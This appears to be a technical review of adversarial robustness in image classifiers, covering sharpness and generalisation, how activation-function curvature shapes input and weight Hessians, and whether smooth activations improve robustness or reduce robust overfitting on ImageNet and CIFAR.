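Sharpness doesn't reliably predict generalisation in ordinary training, even when the measure is corrected for scale. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used a measure that stays the same when the weights are rescaled. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. In several other experiments, sharper networks did better on images unlike those in the training set. These networks weren't adversarially trained, so the results don't contradict Stutz and colleagues, but they show that flatter networks don't always generalise better.

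Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. Robust overfitting usually begins just after a learning rate cut. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue often settles near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, because updates overshoot in directions with higher curvature. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that level from 20 to 200. The cut might therefore make the network sharper and also let it memorise hard images, without the sharpness causing the memorisation.

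Adversarial training may not follow this rule, though. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses a model with two weights and a single example, in which adversarial training ends at a sharpness of order η + c², where c is the attack radius. With η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, that is about 0.02 ignoring constants, far below 200. Lowering the learning rate reduces sharpness in this model, so the model can't explain why real networks become sharper after the learning rate is cut.

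Robustness can also fall where the training loss is nearly flat. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows the straight path from a running average of a network's weights to its latest weights during catastrophic overfitting. Along that path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while robustness to ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77%. The training loss used a weaker attack than the test, so this is a different failure from robust overfitting, but it shows that a flat loss under one attack does not guarantee robustness to a stronger one.

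Flatness around one image also does not rule out an error further away. According to *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), Walter and colleagues found that adversarial examples can themselves lie in flat regions, where the network is confidently wrong.

AWP remains the best evidence that weight curvature matters, because adding it to training improves both robustness and flatness. But it also stops the network from fitting its training images. In measurements by Stutz and colleagues, final robust training error was 43.1% with AWP and 10.7% without it. If memorising hard images causes robust overfitting, AWP could work by preventing that memorisation, and flatness could be a side effect.

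*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* offers some evidence for this alternative. It reports that 60 ResNet-18 networks, trained in six different ways, all misclassified the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images at their most robust checkpoints. It also proves for a simplified network that confident labels on such images lead to memorised noise and a loss of robustness, without assuming that the weights become sharper. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to flatten the loss while letting the network fit those images as closely as before.

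## How does the shape of an activation function change the curvature of a network?

In a simple network made of weights and activation functions, only the activation functions add curvature to the output. The amount depends on their second derivative and on the weights around them.

### Curvature with respect to the input

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x). Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and w₂ holds the units' outgoing weights. When the input changes slightly, each unit's output changes by its slope, σ', times the change in the sum it receives. The gradient of the network's output is therefore

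∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ ( σ'(W₁x) ⊙ w₂ )

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights don't depend on x, so differentiating again turns σ' into σ'' and brings in a second factor of W₁:

∇²f(x) = W₁ᵀ diag( σ''(W₁x) ⊙ w₂ ) W₁

Here diag places the entries of a vector along the diagonal of a matrix. Singla and colleagues use this input Hessian to connect activation functions with robustness. Each hidden unit contributes one term to the Hessian, which is scaled by σ'' because σ'' is the rate at which the unit's slope changes. If every slope stayed constant, the gradient would be the same for all inputs.

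Suppose a unit has incoming weights (2, −1) and an outgoing weight of 1.5. When the weighted sum of its inputs is zero, SiLU has a second derivative of 0.5, so the unit contributes a curvature of 1.5 × 0.5 × (2² + 1²) = 3.75 in its most curved direction. With LiSHT (x·tanh(x)), the second derivative is 2 and the contribution is 15. When the sum is 3, SiLU is almost straight and the unit contributes only −0.24. Activation curvature, max |σ''|, is the largest absolute value of the second derivative, and a unit gets close to it only on images that bring its sum near the point where the function curves most.

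Contributions from different units can have opposite signs and cancel, so the formula gives only an upper limit. The curvature in any direction is at most max |σ''| · max |w₂| · ‖W₁‖², where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ can stretch an input. Halving the maximum activation curvature halves this limit if the weights stay the same, but doubling the first-layer weights quadruples it.

Singla and colleagues combine this Hessian with the bound on the smallest successful perturbation from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They present the argument as intuition and don't claim to prove that lower activation curvature always makes a network more robust. They also measured the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian on test images, using adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with different smooth activations. This eigenvalue was larger for the activations with higher curvature, as the formula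 suggests.

The loss has a further source of curvature. If L is the loss as a function of the output f, its input Hessian is

L''(f) · ∇f∇fᵀ + L'(f) · ∇²f

Only the second term contains σ''. The first term depends on the size of the gradient, so the loss is curved even for a network with linear activations.

### Curvature with respect to the weights

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu and colleagues derive the corresponding result for the weights. They use the squared loss ½(f − y)², where y is the target. For the weight W_ij, which connects input j to hidden unit i, the second derivative of the loss is

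(w₂ᵢ · σ'(zᵢ) · xⱼ)² + (f − y) · w₂ᵢ · σ''(zᵢ) · xⱼ²

where zᵢ is the sum that unit i receives. The first term is the squared gradient of the output with respect to this weight. The second is the residual, f − y, multiplied by a term containing σ''. For an outgoing weight, the second derivative is just the square of the unit's output, so σ'' doesn't appear at all.

The residual determines how much activation curvature matters here. The table compares the second derivative under SiLU and under the parametric version x·sigmoid(βx) at β = 10, for a unit with zᵢ = 0, an outgoing weight of 1.5 and an input of 1. Both activation functions have a slope of 0.5 at zero, but their second derivatives there are 0.5 for SiLU and 5 for the parametric version.

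| Residual f − y | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | −0.19 | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| Parametric SiLU, β = 10 | −6.94 | 0.56 | 8.06 |

A larger σ'' can raise or lower the curvature, depending on the sign of the residual, and has no effect once the network fits the example exactly. Yu and colleagues argue that residuals are typically large in adversarial training, especially in its early and middle stages. But robust overfitting happens late, when the network is fitting its perturbed training images more closely, so the direct effect of σ'' on the curvature of the training loss should be shrinking by then.

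In a deep network, a weight in an early layer also affects every later layer, so the second derivatives of the later activations enter the formula too. Yu and colleagues' formula for deep networks is not exact for three or more hidden layers. It adds up the squared effects of each path from a weight to a later unit, whereas the correct formula squares the total effect of the paths. The correct formula is still linear in σ'', so their main point holds.

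*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) describes the same split for any loss and any network. One part of the weight Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is the Hessian the loss would have if the network were replaced by its linear approximation in the weights. The other part contains the network's second derivatives. Researchers often drop this part because it vanishes when the network fits its data perfectly.

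Dauphin and colleagues showed that the second part can matter in practice. They trained image classifiers without attacks and added a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights. Minimising this penalty requires the Hessian. Without the penalty, networks with ReLU and GELU, another smooth activation, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty grew stronger, up to a point, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU.

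They then changed only the second derivative that the software used, leaving the activation functions and their slopes unchanged. With an artificial second derivative, ReLU nearly matched GELU. GELU did about as badly as unmodified ReLU when they set its second derivative to zero. The second derivative was therefore responsible for the difference.

The result applies to methods that compute second derivatives explicitly. A related method, sharpness-aware minimisation, worked with both activations because it takes a finite step in the weights and recomputes the gradient there. PGD and adversarial weight perturbation also take finite steps, so they too should be less sensitive to the second derivative at a single point.

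### Comparing activation functions

Several popular activations have the form x·g(x), where g rises gradually. The second derivative of such a function at zero is 2g'(0). For SiLU, g is the sigmoid function, which has a slope of 0.25 at zero, so SiLU's second derivative there is 0.5.

In the table, softplus(x) is log(1 + eˣ), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The last column gives the slope far to the right of zero minus the slope far to the left.

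| Activation | Formula | Second derivative at zero | Total change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | 0.25 | 1 |
| SiLU | x·sigmoid(x) | 0.50 | 1 |
| Mish | x·tanh(softplus(x)) | 0.64 | 1 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | 0.80 | 1 |
| LiSHT | x·tanh(x) | 2 | 2 |
| Parametric softplus | log(1 + e^(αx))/α | α/4 | 1 |
| Parametric SiLU | x·sigmoid(βx) | β/2 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0 if x < 0, otherwise x | undefined | 1 |
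| LeakyReLU | kx if x < 0, otherwise x | undefined | 1 − k |

For the smooth functions, the activation curvature equals the second derivative at zero. Mish is a slight exception because its second derivative reaches its maximum of about 0.644 just to the left of zero.

Yu and colleagues incorrectly list Mish's activation curvature as 0.362; direct calculation gives 0.64. Mish is x·tanh(softplus(x)), so its second derivative at zero is twice the slope of tanh(softplus(x)) there. Softplus equals log 2 at zero and tanh(log 2) is 0.6, so that slope is (1 − 0.6²) × 0.5 = 0.32. The incorrect figure would put Mish below SiLU, but Singla and colleagues rank it above SiLU and below GELU, which agrees with the direct calculation.

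The parametric functions let researchers vary activation curvature while keeping the general shape. *RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes parametric softplus with limits on its input, though its formula is written differently. At α = 20, the plotted function is almost indistinguishable from ReLU, and its activation curvature is 5, ten times that of SiLU. A function can therefore look like ReLU and still have a moderate, finite activation curvature.

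### Measuring the curvature of a kink

ReLU's curvature is concentrated at the origin, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the origin and undefined at the origin itself, where software usually sets it to zero, so ReLU can misleadingly appear to be the least curved activation. Dauphin and colleagues explain this using a parametric GELU, x·Φ(βx), which approaches ReLU as β grows. The peak of its second derivative rises in proportion to β and the width of the peak shrinks as 1/β, so the area under the curve is always 1. In the limit, ReLU's second derivative is an infinitely high and narrow spike with the same area.

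The area under an activation function's second derivative is its total change in slope. For activations with a kink, Singla and colleagues use the jump in slope as an approximate curvature, which gives 1 for ReLU and |1 − k| for LeakyReLU. Yu and colleagues list the curvature of both as infinite. A LeakyReLU with k = 0.5 therefore has a low curvature of 0.5 on the first measure but infinite curvature on the second.

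The jump in slope and the largest second derivative are different quantities, so comparing them directly can mislead. SiLU has an activation curvature of 0.5 and ReLU has a jump of 1, but SiLU's slope also changes by 1 in total, spread over a wider range of inputs.

The more relevant measure depends on how far an attack moves a unit's sum. If the sum moves from −0.05 to 0.05, SiLU's slope changes by only 0.05, while ReLU's changes by 1. If it moves from −5 to 5, SiLU's slope changes by 1.05 and ReLU's by 1. A smooth bend makes the gradient steadier only if the change in the sum is small compared with the width of the bend.

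### The same network with a different activation

Activation curvature also has a more basic problem as a measure, because changing the weights can cancel a change in the activation. Parametric SiLU is a rescaled version of plain SiLU:

x·sigmoid(βx) = SiLU(βx)/β

With β = 10 and x = 0.2, both sides equal 0.176. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Noether*, give a general form of this identity and use it to study symmetries in neural networks. Applied to a network with one hidden layer, and writing σ_β for parametric SiLU, it means that

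w₂ᵀ σ_β(W₁x) = (w₂/β)ᵀ SiLU(βW₁x)

Any network with parametric SiLU can therefore switch to plain SiLU and compute the same function. This requires multiplying the first-layer weights and any hidden-unit biases by β and dividing the second-layer weights by β. The same step works for each layer of a deep network.

Głuch and Urbanke don't discuss robustness, but their result has direct consequences for it. With β = 10, the first version has an activation curvature of 5 and the second 0.5. Both make the same prediction for every image, and they have the same adversarial examples and input Hessians. In the formula above, σ'' and the outgoing weights are each ten times smaller in the second version, but the incoming weights are ten times as large and appear twice, so the changes cancel.

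Low curvature in the activation function therefore doesn't limit how sharply a network can curve. The same is true of parametric softplus and parametric GELU, which are also rescaled versions of their plain forms. Even GELU and SiLU differ mostly in scale, because x·sigmoid(1.702x) closely approximates GELU.

LeakyReLU is different, since rescaling its input and output doesn't change its two slopes. But two LeakyReLU units can together reproduce one ReLU unit:

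ReLU(x) = ( LeakyReLU(x) + k·LeakyReLU(−x) ) / (1 − k²)

This works for any k between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units can similarly reproduce a LeakyReLU unit. Either kind of network can therefore represent any function the other can, using at most twice as many hidden units.

As with ReLU networks, rescaling changes the weight Hessian. In the example with β = 10, switching to plain SiLU divides the second derivatives for first-layer weights by 100 and multiplies those for second-layer weights by 100. This makes a measurement by Yu and colleagues harder to interpret. They trained ResNet-18 networks and calculated the root mean square of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which was lowest when activation curvature was between 4 and 10 and higher on either side of that range. Some of this pattern could reflect how each activation distributes the scale between layers, and the networks weren't adversarially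 trained. Still, reducing activation curvature clearly does not always flatten the loss.

### Why the choice can still affect training

Two networks that can express the same functions may still learn different ones. Activation curvature can affect which function a network learns through the starting weights, weight decay, normalisation and the size of the updates.

Because the usual starting weights don't depend on β, a small β makes hidden units almost linear at the start of training, and a large one makes them behave like ReLU. *nGPT* (2024), which describes a language model built from vectors of length 1, gives an extreme example of near-linearity. The inputs to SiLU in that model are dot products of such vectors, with a typical size of about 0.8/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 1,024, the typical size is 0.025, and SiLU is within about 1% of the straight line x/2. The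 model multiplies these inputs by √d to restore the nonlinearity.

Weight decay, the ℓ2 penalty on large weights, penalizes some functions more than others. Suppose a two-layer network with β = 10 has squared weights that add up to 1 in each layer, or 2 in total. To compute the same function with plain SiLU, the squared weights must add up to 100 in the first layer and 0.01 in the second. The penalty is then about 50 times as large, so the same weight decay setting pushes a plain SiLU network more strongly towards gentle bends. Singla and colleagues used the same weight decay for all their activations.

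Normalisation can prevent the weights from compensating. Batch normalisation, which most ResNets use, adjusts each unit's sums to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. If it comes just before the activation, multiplying the weights by β has no effect, because the normalisation divides the factor out. The learned scale can compensate instead, but without it, β restricts what the layer can compute. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) warns that some software turns the scale off by default, which is harmless with ReLU but wrong for parametric SiLU.

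Gradient descent also changes the layers of the two versions at different rates. With β = 10, one update changes the plain SiLU network's first layer 100 times less than the parametric network's, and its second layer 100 times more, measured by the effect on the function the network computes. To make the plain network train in exactly the same way, a researcher would have to rescale its starting weights, multiply the first layer's learning rate by 100 and divide its weight decay by 100, then do the reverse for the second layer. In a network without normalisation, choosing β is therefore equivalent to choosing these settings.

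If β is itself a trainable parameter, its starting value has a lasting influence. Głuch and Urbanke proved that, in the limit of infinitely small updates and without weight decay, the quantity

‖W_h‖² − ‖W_(h+1)‖² − ‖β_h‖²

stays constant throughout training. W_h and W_(h+1) are the weights before and after the activation, ‖·‖² is the sum of squares, and β_h lists the β of each unit in the layer. The rule also holds for each unit separately. If a unit's β rises from 1 to 3, the sum of its squared incoming weights must grow by 8 more than the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Larger incoming weights make the bend sharper still, so in this case training increases the effective curvature in two ways at once.

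An experiment that changes only the activation therefore can't show whether σ'' itself causes the result. To find out, researchers could also train plain SiLU networks with the matching changes to the starting weights, weight decay and learning rates.

### Low-curvature networks

Controlling the curvature of the whole network requires limits on the weights as well as on the activations. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, designed a training method that does both. They measure the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, relative to its slope:

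C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / ( ‖∇f(x)‖ + ε )

Here, f is the loss and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, not the perturbation budget. Multiplying f by a constant barely changes C, so a function doesn't count as less curved just because its gradients are small.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that C for the whole network is at most a sum over its layers. Each layer contributes its own normalised curvature, multiplied by its width and by the largest slopes of the layers up to that point. Linear layers have no curvature, but their slopes magnify the curvature of the activations that follow. The method therefore has three components:

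- The activation is a centred softplus, log((1 + e^(βx))/2)/β, with a trainable β for each layer. As β falls towards zero it approaches x/2, whereas ordinary softplus grows without limit.
- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch an input, so no weight matrix can magnify a change.
- A modified batch normalisation layer can magnify a change by at most a learned factor, γ.

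A penalty on β and log γ then pushes the network towards a linear function. SiLU would not suit this bound because at about −1.28 its slope is zero but its second derivative is not, which makes its normalised curvature very large there.

Srinivas and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. The baseline uses softplus with β = 1,000, which is practically ReLU. The gradient penalty discourages large gradients with respect to the image. Accuracies are percentages, and robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

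| Training method | Normalised curvature | Gradient norm | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 270.9 | 19.7 | 77.4 | 37.6 |
| Low-curvature network | 69.5 | 22.0 | 77.3 | 39.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 89.5 | 8.9 | 77.2 | 61.1 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 25.3 | 9.9 | 77.3 | 63.4 |
| Adversarial training | 63.8 | 8.0 | 77.0 | 64.7 |

The low-curvature network had about a quarter of the baseline's curvature but was only about two points more robust, because its gradients were no smaller. The gradient penalty alone increased robustness by more than 23 points. This agrees with the perturbation bound, which depends on the gradient as well as the curvature.

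Only the last row involves adversarial training, and the experiment doesn't compare checkpoints, so it can't show whether low curvature reduces robust overfitting. The supplement to *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* reports a more relevant test, in which adding the low-curvature method and the gradient penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under a stronger version of PGD from 55.2% to 59.2%. The test doesn't separate the effect of low curvature from that of the gradient penalty.

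Srinivas and colleagues also test each component on its own in the supplement. Spectral normalisation alone left curvature at 358.9, no better than the baseline, presumably because the batch normalisation layers made up for the lost scale. Centred softplus alone reduced it to 57.5, even though the weights could have cancelled the change. Changing and penalising the activation was therefore enough to reduce curvature in this network. They still recommend controlling every component, since other architectures might compensate for a change to only one.

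They also found that gradients and Hessians were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while normalised curvature was nearly the same on both. This is probably because the network fits its training images closely. When the loss on an image is close to zero, the gradient and Hessian both shrink, so dividing the Hessian's size by the gradient's removes most of the difference.

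## Why did smooth activations make ImageNet models more robust?

The idea that smooth activations help adversarial training comes largely from one ImageNet study. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) replaced ReLU with SiLU in a ResNet-50, which raised its robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% without reducing clean accuracy. They attributed the gain to better gradients during training, not to less overfitting. Later ImageNet studies also found a gain, but it was much smaller when training used a multi-step attack.

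### The gradient-quality argument

Ordinary training uses gradients only to update the weights. Adversarial training also uses them to construct the perturbed images, so poor gradients can harm both steps. Xie and colleagues argued that ReLU gives poor gradients because of its kink at the origin.

If a hidden unit's summed input is −0.05, ReLU's slope is 0, so the unit contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a tiny change to the image would switch it on. An attack that computes the gradient only once cannot correct this. Xie and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth function, parametric softplus with α = 10, whose slope is sigmoid(10x). The slope is 0.38 at −0.05 and 0.62 at 0.05, so the unit affects the gradient before it switches on.

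The smooth slope, sigmoid(10x), only approximates ReLU's slope, but it can be a better guide than the exact slope for a large step. It equals the average of ReLU's slope when logistic noise with a scale of 0.1 is added to x, so it takes nearby inputs into account.

### Changing only the gradients

Xie and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 for 100 epochs with a one-step attack. The attack's perturbation budget and step size were both 4/255. They measured robust accuracy with 200-step PGD at the same budget.

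To isolate the effect of the gradients, they kept ReLU in the forward pass, which computes the network's output. In the backward pass, which computes gradients, they replaced ReLU's slope with that of parametric softplus. They did this for the attack, the weight update, or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
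| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Attack only | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Weight update only | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Using the smooth slope in the weight update contributed more of the gain than using it in the attack. The change to the weight update also reduced the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59, so the network fitted its training data better. If the change had helped by reducing overfitting, the training loss would more likely have risen.

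The smooth slope made the attack stronger, but only slightly against a robust network. When Xie and colleagues used it in a one-step attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 48.7% to 48.0%. On an ordinary ResNet-50, it fell from 16.9% to 12.9%.

All four networks in the table are plain ReLU networks once training ends, so the 3.9-point gain can't come from a less curved activation in the finished network. This is the study's best evidence for the gradient-quality argument.

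Xie and colleagues also checked whether extra computation could make up for ReLU's poor gradients. Training with a two-step attack raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Training for 200 epochs instead of 100 lowered the training loss to 2.62 and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

### Replacing ReLU completely

Using parametric softplus in the forward pass as well as the backward pass raised robust accuracy from 36.9% to 38.7%. Using it in the backward pass alone therefore accounted for about two thirds of its total gain over ReLU. Other smooth activations reached higher robust accuracy.

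| Activation | Activation curvature | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | undefined | 33.0 |
| Parametric softplus, α = 10 | 2.5 | 38.7 |
| SmoothReLU | 400 at the start of training | 40.3 |
| ELU, α = 1 | 1 | 41.1 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 42.3 |

Larger networks also benefited. A ResNet-152, which is about three times as deep, reached 39.4% with ReLU and 46.0% with SiLU. The largest network that Xie and colleagues trained with both activations reached 46.3% with ReLU and 51.2% with SiLU.

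SmoothReLU is their own design. Most smooth activations differ from ReLU in a second way, because they give nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause, Xie and colleagues made SmoothReLU zero for all negative inputs and

x − log(αx + 1)/α

for positive ones. Its slope rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, and its second derivative peaks at α, just to the right of zero.

Training adjusts α separately for each layer, starting from 400. At that value SmoothReLU is almost identical to ReLU. Its slope reaches 0.9 by x = 0.0225, and at x = 1 the two functions differ by 0.015. The starting curvature is also far above the range of 4 to 10 that Yu and colleagues later found best. Yet SmoothReLU beat parametric softplus, whose curvature is 2.5, so low curvature can't fully explain these results.

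SmoothReLU is also hard to explain with the gradient-quality argument. With α = 400, its gradients are nearly the same as ReLU's for all but a few units. Either α fell substantially during training, which would also have lowered the curvature, or something else contributed to the robustness gain.

### ELU and CELU

Xie and colleagues also compared ELU with CELU, a variant without a kink. ELU equals x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. Its slope jumps from α to 1 at zero, so it is smooth only when α = 1. CELU replaces eˣ with e^(x/α), which makes the slopes match for every α. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

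| α | Jump in ELU's slope | ELU | CELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 40.8 | 41.2 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 39.1 | 40.8 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 34.9 | 40.9 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 33.2 | 40.6 |

ELU became less robust as its kink grew, while CELU hardly changed. At α = 2, ELU's slope jumps by 1, as ReLU's does, and its robust accuracy is almost the same as ReLU's 33.0%. A small kink reduced robustness only slightly, so the size of the jump seems to matter, not strict smoothness. Singla and colleagues later argued that an activation need not be smooth at all if its curvature is low.

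The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because raising α also makes ELU up to twice as steep for negative inputs, which could reduce robustness by itself. CELU's slope never exceeds 1. Raising α from 1 to 2 halves its activation curvature, which is 1/α, but this did not improve robustness.

### Mixed results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a one-step attack and a budget of 8/255, then tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus, GELU and SmoothReLU improved robustness over ReLU by 0.7 points (GELU) to 2.3 points (softplus). But SiLU, the best activation on ImageNet, was significantly worse than ReLU, and so was ELU.

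These two networks also had higher training error than the ReLU network, by 4.1 points with SiLU and 10.6 points with ELU, so they were underfitting the training images rather than overfitting. Xie and colleagues suspected that their training settings were the cause and left the question to future work. In the multi-step experiments by Stutz and colleagues, by contrast, SiLU had a lower final training error than ReLU.

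*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that smooth activations work well only if weight decay is not applied to the learned scale and shift in batch normalisation. This is probably because shrinking the scale makes SiLU almost linear, which limits what the network can fit, whereas ReLU keeps the same shape at any scale.

### Does the gain survive stronger attacks?

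Xie and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks only with PGD, which can overestimate robustness. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) also trained ResNet-50 networks for 100 epochs with a one-step attack, but tested them with both PGD and AutoAttack. GELU's advantage over ReLU was 8.0 points under 100-step PGD and 9.1 points under AutoAttack, so a weak test doesn't explain the gain.

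Smooth activations may have made ImageNet models more robust because the attack used in training was weak. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that Xie and colleagues used weak training attacks when they found the gain, and it reports a less clear trend on CIFAR-10. If smooth activations mainly compensate for an attack that computes only one gradient, they should help less when the attack takes several steps.

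The most direct test on ImageNet, and apparently the latest, is by Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They took a ResNet-50 trained on clean images and made versions with GELU and SiLU. Swapping the activation reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained all the versions, including the one with ReLU, for three epochs. They then trained each for 50 epochs with three-step PGD.

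*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also reports ResNet-50 results, using a much shorter one-step recipe. The table compares the four studies, with robust accuracy in per cent. All the tests used a budget of 4/255.

| Study | Attack steps in training | Test | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 1 | 200-step PGD | 33.0 | – | 42.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | 1 | AutoAttack | 26.41 | 35.51 | – |
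| Peng and colleagues | 1 | 10-step PGD | 30.59 | 33.12 | 34.07 |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 3 | AutoAttack | 31.60 | 32.64 | 33.40 |

With the three-step attack, GELU still gained 1.0 point over ReLU and SiLU gained 1.8. SiLU's gain was only about a fifth of the 9.3 points that Xie and colleagues found. The experiment may understate the benefit, because the starting weights came from a ReLU network and the batch normalisation statistics stayed fixed. The differences are also small, so repeated runs would be useful.

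The number of attack steps can't be the only reason the gain shrank, since Peng and colleagues found a gain of just 3.5 points for SiLU with a one-step attack. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides a closer comparison, because the same group trained the same two networks with both one-step and multi-step attacks. One network used ReLU, and the other used SiLU and had one fewer normalisation layer in each block. The SiLU network's advantage under ten-step PGD was 3.3 points after one-step training and 2.5 points after multi-step training. Most of this probably came from SiLU, because removing the normalisation layer added only 0.4 points in the one-step experiments. Under AutoAttack, the multi-step networks reached 41.44% with ReLU and 44.14% with SiLU.

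In these results, a smooth activation improves robustness on ImageNet by roughly one to three points under multi-step training. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a somewhat larger gain on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, where accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 60.5% with ReLU to 64.1% with SiLU.

Changes to the training recipe can matter much more than the activation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used a two-step attack to train ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with GELU activations. Three changes to the recipe raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.1% to 48.6%: starting from a network trained on clean images, altering the training images more heavily, and training for longer. Since GELU is standard in many modern architectures, the fact that they are more robust than older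 ReLU networks is little evidence about the effect of the activation itself.

Smoothness makes a far larger difference when training penalises the gradient directly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained their three networks on clean images only, with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.82% with ReLU, 30.00% with GELU and 30.58% with SiLU. ReLU probably did worse because it lacks a useful second derivative, as with the weight-gradient penalty that Dauphin and colleagues tested.

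### Was robust overfitting involved?

Xie and colleagues did not measure robust overfitting. They report neither the robust generalisation gap nor the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one. They used early stopping only when training their largest models, to guard against catastrophic overfitting.

Their 200-epoch ReLU run looks like robust overfitting, because training loss fell and clean accuracy rose while robust accuracy declined. If the 100-epoch ReLU network had also lost some robustness by the end of training, and the SiLU network had lost less, part of the 9.3-point gain could come from reduced overfitting. This might also help explain why Peng and colleagues found a smaller gain with a recipe of only 15 epochs. Testing the idea would require measuring robust test accuracy at every epoch for both activations.

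## Do low-curvature activations reduce robust overfitting?

Singla and colleagues tracked robustness late in training, which the ImageNet comparisons of activation functions did not do. They trained networks with different activations against a multi-step attack, continued long after robustness had peaked, and compared the best checkpoint with the final one. Low-curvature activations greatly narrowed the robust generalisation gap and reduced the late fall in robust accuracy, but they didn't produce a more robust network on CIFAR-10.

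### Five activations on two datasets

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. They chose the best checkpoint using a held-out 10% of the training images, and measured robust accuracy by attacking each test image with 20-step PGD from five random starting points. They expected lower activation curvature to narrow the gap and make the networks more robust, because activation curvature contributes to the input Hessian.

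The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and the gap and drop in percentage points. Activation curvature falls from 2 for LiSHT to 0.5 for SiLU, and ReLU is the baseline.

| Dataset | Activation | Training, end | Test, best | Test, end | Gap at end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiSHT | 92.27 | 50.31 | 47.21 | 45.1 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 82.46 | 51.06 | 49.25 | 33.2 | 1.8 |
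| CIFAR-10 | GELU | 65.45 | 50.15 | 49.31 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mish | 57.00 | 49.62 | 49.18 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 56.15 | 49.41 | 48.91 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiSHT | 93.58 | 22.48 | 18.62 | 75.0 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 79.87 | 25.91 | 18.81 | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | GELU | 57.96 | 26.33 | 21.56 | 36.4 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mish | 39.65 | 25.88 | 24.27 | 15.4 | 1.6 |
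| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 37.81 | 25.82 | 24.29 | 13.5 | 1.5 |

On CIFAR-10, SiLU narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy almost entirely by reducing training accuracy, which was 26 points lower than with ReLU. Robust accuracy fell by 0.5 points from the best checkpoint to the final one with SiLU, compared with 1.8 points with ReLU, but only because SiLU's best checkpoint was about 1.7 points less robust than ReLU's. The final SiLU network was no more robust than the final ReLU network.

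The result was much better on CIFAR-100, where SiLU raised final robust accuracy from 18.81% to 24.29%. The best checkpoints had almost equal robust accuracy, so the smaller drop was a real reduction in robust overfitting. The gap was again a poor guide to the drop, since LiSHT had the widest gap on CIFAR-100 but lost only about half as much robust accuracy late in training as ReLU.

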